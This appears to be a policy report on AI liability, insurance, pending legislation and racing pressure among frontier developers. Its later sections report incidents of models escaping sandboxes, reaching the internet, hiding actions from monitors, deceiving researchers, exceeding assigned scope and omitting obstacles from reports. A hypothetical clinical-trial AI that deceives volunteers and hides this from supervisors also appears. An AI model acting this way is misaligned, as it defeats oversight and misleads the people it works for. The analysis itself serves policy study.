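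Families, survivors, the school district and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. As Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* notes, a court there might award more than a Canadian one, and the province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school. When claimants announced 30 more lawsuits in September, the province's premier blamed OpenAI for the scale of the litigation and accused it of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

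OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss that month, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. In a November filing, it used several of the defences from the hospital example:

- **No duty.** California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI argues that neither ChatGPT nor the company is a licensed psychotherapist.
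- **No product.** It describes ChatGPT as a "dynamic online service", which product liability law would not cover.
- **Protected speech.** It claims First Amendment protection for conversations with the chatbot.
- **No specific warning.** None of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to OpenAI.

If the employees did recommend calling the police, the claimants have unusually good evidence of breach. Causation looks harder to prove, because they would have to show that a warning in June 2025 would have led the police to prevent a shooting eight months later. Basing liability on what staff noticed could discourage companies from reviewing dangerous accounts, unless courts also hold companies responsible for failing to review them.

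In late November, the judge had not yet decided whether the cases could go ahead. On 17 December, she plans to hear OpenAI's request to move them to British Columbia.

A federal court in Florida is considering similar arguments about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI contends that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also denies responsibility for a criminal's use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the claimants amended their complaints, OpenAI asked the court on 25 November to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

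### What remains undecided about catastrophic harm

Even if the claimants win all these cases, the rulings will answer only some of the questions a catastrophe would raise. In the chatbot cases, the court has a transcript and knows who the user was, which system replied and what it said. After an engineered epidemic, investigators might not know who released the pathogen, let alone which of several models had helped. A claimant who couldn't connect the outbreak to one developer would fail under every route to liability.

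Product liability may also fail to cover unreleased models, because it generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product. If an internal model escapes during a test and attacks a power company, the developer can argue that it never supplied anything. The victims would then have to prove negligence or persuade a court that testing such a model is an abnormally dangerous activity.

State governments have begun to sue over this kind of event. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem all the leading developers face. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Their complaints are mainly about harm to children and false claims of safety,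 but Iowa's has a separate count on testing autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

In November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a California court to halt the development of dangerous frontier models. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a series of incidents with autonomous agents and relies partly on harm that has not happened yet. Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată* reports that Florida has a pending request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision.

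These suits could establish whether reckless testing breaks state law. But claims for court orders or civil penalties do not settle how victims would prove causation after a disaster, or how a court would divide the damages among those responsible. A ruling that a developer must pay also would not help victims much if the damages exceeded the developer's assets.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Whether software counts as a product is still disputed in American courts. EU countries must apply the new rules to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

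Suppose the hospital is in Belgium and the firm launched its agent in 2027. The woman's family could sue the firm without proving it was careless. It could also sue the developer if the model counts as a defective component, which seems likely where the agent cannot work without it. The family would need to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, given how others could foreseeably use it. A court could still decide that deliberate crime falls outside that expectation. But if it found that a defect helped cause the death, the criminal's part would not reduce what the companies owed the family.

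The directive also makes proof easier. Once the family has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the family shows that what is to be presumed is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The companies can try to rebut these presumptions. In the example of the 100 attacks, a presumption could help a family that had no access to the developer's data, but not once the evidence showed that the check would probably have made no difference.

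Developers can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although some countries may exclude this defence. Because researchers understand little about why frontier models behave as they do, the defence could cover many unexpected failures. It would be weaker if other developers had already reported the same type of failure.

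The directive helps only individuals, and only with certain losses, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data. The hospital could not use it to recover its $150 million. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped companies as well as individuals with claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. A Belgian hospital would therefore have to rely on its contracts and Belgian negligence law.

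### What lawsuits reveal, and how settlements stop it

In an American lawsuit that survives a motion to dismiss, each side can usually demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. This stage, called discovery, can uncover internal emails about a release decision or the results of unpublished tests. California officials have no comparable power under SB 53. A family suing a developer over a death could therefore learn more about the developer's safety decisions than the state agency that receives its reports.

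The public sees this material only if it enters the court record and the judge does not seal it. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI asked the court to seal the account's full history, more than 29,000 messages over 4,000 pages. It argued that releasing the messages could harm a police investigation, and cited privacy in British Columbia and a US law on stored communications. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), she noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy.

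Corley allowed the parties to black out one name and any practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons. They must file the rest of the complaints publicly on 8 December and then propose redactions to the full logs. Her order shows that a court can remove dangerous details without hiding how a company's product responded. Regulators everywhere will be able to read the conversations and compare them with OpenAI's account.

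Lawsuits are an unreliable way to keep governments informed. They start after someone has been harmed, they take years, and the documents companies hand over are limited to the dispute. A judge may also bar the claimant from showing a company's records to anyone else.

Settlements can end the process before any of this happens. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' claims, including Garcia's, without disclosing the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Miller (2026) contrasts this with the social media companies, which chose to fight similar claims in court (*Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot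 safety*).

Both sides can have good reasons to settle. Suppose a family expects to win $5 million on average at trial, and the developer expects documents released at trial to cost it another $20 million by encouraging further lawsuits. Ignoring legal fees, both gain from any settlement between $5 million and $25 million, such as $12 million. The family gets its money years sooner and avoids a painful trial, but other victims and the government lose evidence that neither party had any reason to value.

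Some states limit secrecy in such cases. Florida, for example, restricts court orders and agreements that conceal a public hazard. Such laws can keep existing evidence from being concealed, but if the parties settle before discovery, the developer may never have to hand over its documents. Cases brought by state attorneys general are more promising for disclosure, because attorneys general can often demand records before they sue and usually publish settlement terms.

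## Would stricter liability or compulsory insurance make developers more careful?

Under existing tort law, a developer cannot be sure whether it would have to pay for a catastrophe. Several proposals aim to make developers more careful by making payment more likely.

### The deterrence argument

The case for using liability this way has four premises:

1. A developer chooses the precautions that minimise its own total costs, meaning the precautions themselves plus the damages it expects to pay.
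2. It has to pay for all the harm its models cause.
3. It has enough money to pay.
4. It knows its risks and its possible precautions at least as well as anyone else.

If all four are true, the developer will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and officials don't need to know which precautions those are. That is attractive when governments know much less than the companies. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares liability with a carbon tax. A tax suits climate change because a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whoever emits it. Nobody can measure the danger of a training run that way, but people can often trace the harm afterwards to a particular system and company.

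Economists' proof that liability makes companies more careful relies on demanding assumptions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists these as perfectly rational and informed companies, no other market failures, and courts that work as the law intends. The effect on frontier AI developers would depend on how far their industry departs from these assumptions.

### A developer that cannot pay

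Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer has $100 billion in assets that a court could reach, it expects to pay only $100 million. With probability *p*, harm *L* and reachable assets *A*:

expected payment = *p* × min(*L*, *A*)

Suppose a safeguard costing $200 million would halve the probability. It would reduce the public's expected losses by $500 million but the developer's by only $50 million, so a developer that counted only its own costs would leave it out. Stricter liability rules don't change this calculation, because the developer already stands to lose everything it has.

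Such a company is judgment-proof, and there is good evidence of this problem in other industries. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas producers in Texas. After the state required them to post bonds against clean-up costs, some small firms with poor environmental records left the business, and environmental outcomes improved.

Trout expected this to be the main problem in frontier AI too, and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He puts more weight on the race for customers, overconfident founders, and rivals benefiting from a company's safety research without paying for it. His test is fair for a $20 billion accident, which the richest developers could survive, but weaker for a $1 trillion catastrophe, which no developer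 could pay for in full.

### Strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes strict liability for frontier AI development, as already exists for blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

The main benefit of strict liability is that it encourages safety research. Suppose $20 million of research has a one-in-ten chance of producing a monitor that would prevent $500 million in expected harm, giving the research an expected value to the public of $50 million. Under negligence, a developer can skip it, because a court is unlikely to call a company careless for failing to invent something. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm that existing safeguards fail to prevent, so it gains from finding better ones. Courts also don't have to decide what reasonable care required, although claimants must still prove causation.

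Critics worry that stricter liability would discourage innovation. Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, only discourages work whose risks exceed its benefits. But a developer doesn't collect all the benefits. If a model would bring $40 billion in benefits and $8 billion in expected harm, and the developer would earn only $5 billion, full liability would stop the project even though its benefits exceed its harm. Weil would use subsidies to reward the wider benefits. The government would then have to estimate those benefits, so it would again need some of the knowledge that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

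The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers for defects. Hawley's newer bill with Senator Chris Murphy uses a standard closer to negligence. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill includes criminal penalties, and Murphy wants executives to risk prison, which would deter them even when the company has no money left.

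### Punitive damages for near misses

No court could make a developer pay for a $1 trillion disaster, which is an example of the judgment-proof problem. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each injured participant receives another $20 million.

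Weil accepts that the jury's 0.2% is a guess, but any regulator deciding how strict to be has to make a similar guess, and the jury at least knows how one system failed.

The $2 billion award is the right size only if every deployment this dangerous leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay only $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to bring the expected payment back to $2 billion. The rarer near misses are, the larger the award must be, until the developer can't pay that either. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely.

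Developers might also suppress the small failures without reducing the large risk. A company could train its agents never to deceive trial volunteers but leave them just as likely to deceive in other settings. Weil replies in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the damages formula should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is sensible in principle, but the jury would have to estimate another number that nobody can measure.

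American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil proposes that courts or legislatures drop this requirement. The punitive award in his example is also 200 times the compensation. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times or more will satisfy the Constitution, and a state legislature cannot repeal that limit.

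### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Compulsory insurance can still increase care if the insurer inspects the developer and charges more for greater risk, since the developer then pays for some of that risk every year instead of only after a disaster. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Under this proposal, a developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model.

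Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, estimates that the most commercial cover any company could assemble is about $20 billion. Here is what that would add in the $1 trillion example, if the insurer charged exactly the expected loss:

| Developer's reachable assets | Expected cost to developer, uninsured | With $20 billion of cover | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
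| $1 billion | $1 million | $21 million | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $120 million | $1 billion |

The small developer's stake rises 21-fold, while the large developer's rises by a fifth. Both still ignore most of the harm.

The effect of compulsory insurance also depends on the details of the requirement. Trout expects little from a rule that made many companies carry about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the biggest developers would buy their policies from captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would not let captives provide it.

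He doubts that insurers would offer this voluntarily. From conversations with them, he expects a policy for a few hundred million dollars to cost 6% to 10% of its limit each year, and the market to fail well before limits reach $2 billion. The government would therefore have to encourage developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or threaten to force insurers into a joint pool.

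At an annual premium of 10% of coverage, a $300 million policy costs $30 million a year. If the annual chance of a full payout were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be $300,000, so almost all of the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty. Such a premium discourages a company from building the model at all. Adding a safeguard lowers the premium only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard works, and insurers would have to rely on the same imperfect evaluations as everyone else.

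### The nuclear precedent

American insurers would not cover nuclear power plants in the industry's early days. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this with strict liability for reactor operators, a mix of private and public insurance, and a federal government backstop.

Today each US nuclear operator buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims. Because operators may have to pay for a rival's accident, they have a reason to care about their rivals' safety. The specialist insurer also employs nuclear engineers, who inspect the plants and help set the premiums.

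*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. But about 95 reactors share the nuclear pool, whereas five frontier developers would each have to contribute more than $3 billion to raise $16 billion, enough to cover 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss. Insurers would also find it harder to agree on what counts as an "AI incident" than on what counts as a meltdown, especially if an attacker used several companies' models.

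Scholars disagree about whether an AI scheme should copy the nuclear scheme's cap on liability. Weil opposes a cap because it would leave the public to bear the worst outcomes. He argues that even if a cap makes sense for nuclear power, where regulators know how to make a plant safe, it doesn't for AI, because nobody knows which rules would be enough. Trout would accept a high cap, since he doubts that developers would take much more care once their potential liability passed a certain level. In the earlier example, a cap of $100 billion would change nothing, because the developer has no more than that to lose. A cap of $16 billion would cut its expected payment from $100 million to $16 million.

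### What insurers are doing

Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risk. Carrier Management (2026) describes a standard clause that removes injury, property damage and some other harms "arising out of" generative AI from a company's general liability policy. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says that the clause is optional and that the insurer Berkley has written its own "absolute" AI exclusion. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. A filing only lets an insurer use the clause, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) found that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use it.

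Insurers sell specialist AI policies, but the cover is small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, a third of the cost of the single hospital shutdown in the earlier example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the paper that the billions in cover that large developers want do not exist "on planet Earth". He has policies to sell, but Anthropic, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem to investors, warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic has already had to pay part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself because its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers (2026),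 in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

Requiring developers to carry insurance against very large losses now would therefore amount to a ban on deployment, unless the government also helped create an insurer to provide it. Some in the industry want the government to pay for losses above a certain level. Unless the government charged developers for this guarantee, it would recreate the moral hazard that the insurance was meant to reduce. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests the smaller step of requiring developers that sell to the government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

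### Shifting the burden of proof

A court normally rejects a claim if the evidence is missing. If the developer had to prove that it did not cause the harm, missing evidence would instead count against the developer, which could have kept that evidence. The EU's new product liability rules do this in part, through presumptions that a developer can rebut.

In the earlier example of 100 hospital attacks, each costing $150 million, an identity check would have spared 42 hospitals. If the developer had the burden of proof and nobody had records showing how many attacks the check would have prevented, the developer would lose all 100 cases and pay $15 billion, although the check could have prevented only $6.3 billion of the damage. If it did have the records, it would win every case, because the check would probably have made no difference to any given hospital. Putting the burden on developers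 therefore gives them a strong reason to keep records, but the damages they pay still wouldn't match the harm the check could have prevented.

Proportional damages would give the developer the right incentives. Each hospital would recover 42% of its loss, or $63 million, and the developer would pay $6.3 billion in total. Courts in some US states already do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. The difficulty is estimating the 42%.

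### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. This can encourage the required precautions, but it removes the incentive to take others. For example, if certification protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would save $5 million by skipping a further precaution that would prevent $50 million in expected harm. Some incentive remains if certification creates only a presumption of reasonable care, which a claimant can rebut.

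The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability for errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work for clients. In return, the developer would have to publish technical documents about the model, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. This is reasonably well suited to a doctor who can read the documents and check the output, but it offers little to a stranger whom the model harms.

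Under Illinois's SB 3444, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety, security and transparency reports, according to a Wired description quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Those harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, even when the model helped someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" in Fortune (2026).

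The bill would give developers the wrong incentives. A merely careless developer could face claims for 99 deaths but not for 100, so it would be better off if the disaster were slightly worse. It would also qualify for this protection by publishing reports, which is much easier than making a model safe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a narrower safe harbour that would protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. Outsiders could then look for faults without fear of a lawsuit, and developers would still be liable for those faults.

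### Where the bills stand

| Measure | Effect on liability | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Federal product liability claims against developers | Introduced September 2025 |
| RISE Act, US Senate | Protection for errors in professional use, in return for disclosure | Introduced June 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, US Senate | Civil and criminal liability for failing to safeguard agents against hacking | Announced October 2026 |
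| CLAIM Act, US House | Easier lawsuits by third parties against developers | Draft of 7 October 2026 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Protection from claims over critical harms | Sent to a Senate committee in February 2026 |

Representative Lori Trahan wrote the CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Like the FRONTIER Act, the federal bills will lapse in January unless they pass before then. A critic quoted by Capitol Fax said SB 3444 had a slim chance of passing, and Illinois has since enacted a different frontier AI law, SB 315. Its compulsory audits start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*).

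### Could more liability backfire?

Insurers may be unable to price harm that has never happened. Trout finds that they have coped fairly well with dangers they recognised but could not measure, such as nuclear accidents, and badly with ones they had not considered, such as the terrorist attacks of September 2001. For AI, he expects them to base prices on crude measures such as the size of a developer's operations and the industries it serves. Prices set this way can slow a dangerous activity but do little to make it safer. Insurers can also refuse cover to a company that lacks a basic safeguard, as cyber insurers do with clients that rely on passwords alone.

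The cost of compulsory insurance could fall hardest on small firms. Limiting it to frontier developers would avoid most of this, and Trout suggests that any requirement for smaller ones could rise with their level of activity. Few insurers would cover a developer that has published a model's weights, because it can't monitor users or withdraw the model and could face claims for years over versions that other people had altered. Weil would probably regard insurers' refusal as a useful warning, but at present they also refuse much safer business. A developer abroad with no American assets could ignore the rule, and Weil doubts that a treaty to enforce foreign judgments is feasible.

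Developers also pay damages only after the harm has happened. Weil answers that companies act more carefully if they expect to pay, so he wants legislatures to settle the rules early instead of leaving them to years of litigation. This argument is weaker for developers whose leaders do not believe a catastrophe will happen.

Liability can also discourage internal testing, because tests create evidence for claimants. The problem is worst under negligence, where a company's knowledge helps determine whether it was careless. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it knew about a fault, so ignorance doesn't reduce what it owes, and finding the fault early can save it a lot of money. Weil's punitive damages would bring the problem back, since a jury would want to see any internal estimate of catastrophic risk. Insurers could require the test results as a condition of cover,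 although Trout notes that some insurers have instead helped clients avoid liability by hiding information.

### When liability can replace regulation

Liability can provide most of the incentive for developers to be careful when a company can afford to pay for the harm, victims can trace the harm to the company, and it happens often enough for insurers to learn from it. For example, if every developer expected to pay when its agents deleted customers' files, government rules on how agents should handle files would add little.

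An engineered epidemic meets none of the three conditions. Weil still wants liability to be the main tool, with regulation filling gaps such as theft by foreign governments and the indirect effects of publishing a model's weights. The scholars he was answering, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. For catastrophes, their argument is stronger. In the $1 trillion example, the developer's assets would cover only 10% of the expected harm, and the proposals for making developers answer for the rest depend on near misses that may never come to court or on insurance that nobody sells. Liability is still worth having, because being liable for even part of the harm gives a developer some reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions.

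Congress could also weaken liability while appearing to strengthen it. In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a federal duty for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, while blocking states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks (Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). If the restriction on states covered ordinary tort claims and only the federal government could enforce the new duty, victims of a catastrophe would have fewer ways to sue than they have now.

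## Does commercial pressure override safety commitments?

A developer can lose customers on the day a rival releases a better model, but it faces the consequences of a disaster later, if at all. Simple game-theory models show how this difference in timing can lead even careful companies to cut their testing short, and developers' decisions in 2026 provide a rough check on the theory.

### Two companies and one month of testing

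Suppose two developers have each finished a model and must decide whether to test it for another month or ship it now. Their profits depend on what both of them do:

| | B tests | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10 each | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| A ships early | A earns 14, B earns 4 | 7 each |

If B tests, A earns 14 by shipping early and 10 by testing. If B ships early, A earns 7 by doing the same and 4 by testing. A earns more by shipping early in both cases, and B is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both ship early and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both tested.

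These profits don't include harm to the public. Suppose each early release causes an expected harm of 6 to other people. The total for everyone is then 20 if both companies test, 12 if one ships early and 2 if both do. If a company had to pay for the whole harm, shipping early would earn it 8 against a rival that tested and 1 against a rival that didn't, so it would do better to test in either case. If it paid for only half, shipping early against a rival that tested would earn it 11, which is still more than it would earn by testing.

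The dilemma also disappears if a company expects an early release to cost it more than 4 in lost customers, lawsuits and resignations. So whether frontier developers face this dilemma depends on how much of the damage from a bad release they bear.

### More rivals and more rounds

An informal agreement to test becomes harder to keep as the number of rival companies grows. If each company has an independent 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 90% with two companies and 77% with five.

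Repeated play helps, because companies release several models a year and can retaliate. Suppose each tests for as long as the other does, and ships early in every later round if the other cheats once. A cheat gains 4 in the round when it cheats and loses 3 in each round after that. Let *δ* be the value a company places on the next round relative to the current one. Testing pays if:

3*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4

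This gives *δ* ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57, so the agreement holds if both companies value the next round at least 57% as much as this one.

Secrecy makes the condition stricter. If the rival takes two rounds to notice the cheating, the cheater collects the extra 4 twice, and *δ* has to be at least 0.76. Slow detection is probably closer to the real situation, since outsiders can rarely see how thoroughly a developer tests. Retaliation is also less of a deterrent if a company is about to run out of money or believes that the next model will settle the contest permanently.

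### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that last possibility as a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

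A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when:

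*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and his co-writers also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *μ* is 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
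| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams, greater enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information about how capable each team is all raise the risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

In the model, the information that is risky to share is about capability. In the repeated game, companies cooperate more easily when they can see each other's safety work. Together, the two results favour having developers publish their safety work and send details of unreleased capabilities confidentially to a regulator.

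The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes one race with one winner, whereas several AI companies can sell similar products at the same time. But its teams race even though they would fully share in any disaster, so a company's fear for its own survival may not be enough to keep it careful.

### Promises that gave way

Anthropic used to promise in its safety framework that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped the promise in February. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

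Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Such a clause could in theory make everyone more careful, because a rival gains less from cutting corners if OpenAI will do the same. The threat of retaliation has a similar effect in the repeated game. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it could be wrong. Both policies are good evidence that the companies expect competition to affect their choices, but they don't show that either company has yet released a more dangerous model as a result.

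The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests save time, but they don't replace weeks of people trying new ways to get a model to misbehave.

Studies of voluntary commitments give mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a company with good security that it kept secret would have scored badly.

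Safety researchers compete with paying customers for computing power. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling highly capable AI. Fortune reported the following year, citing unnamed sources, that the company never delivered it. By then, OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the research.

A New York Times investigation published in September 2026 found that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). This fits the theory that commercial pressure overrides safety commitments, although a company can also ignore warnings without pressure from competitors.

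### The pauses of 2026

Developers also held back several times in 2026, which is hard to explain if commercial pressure always wins.

| Decision | Trigger | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some frontier training (August) | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox | Over; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Over after 11 days |
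| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model exceeded its authorised scope in internal tests | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic delays pre-training its next model (November) | No incident, according to the company | Continues until at least January |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date. Another model got out only weeks later.

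During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause led to real improvements, but 11 days is a short time for repairs on this scale.

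METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due. It launched two days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated battle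 between the two companies for business customers. The date alone doesn't show that competition rushed the release.

It is also unclear how much safer the replacement is. In its own report, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 and not with the shelved GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the problems that stopped GPT-6.1's release.

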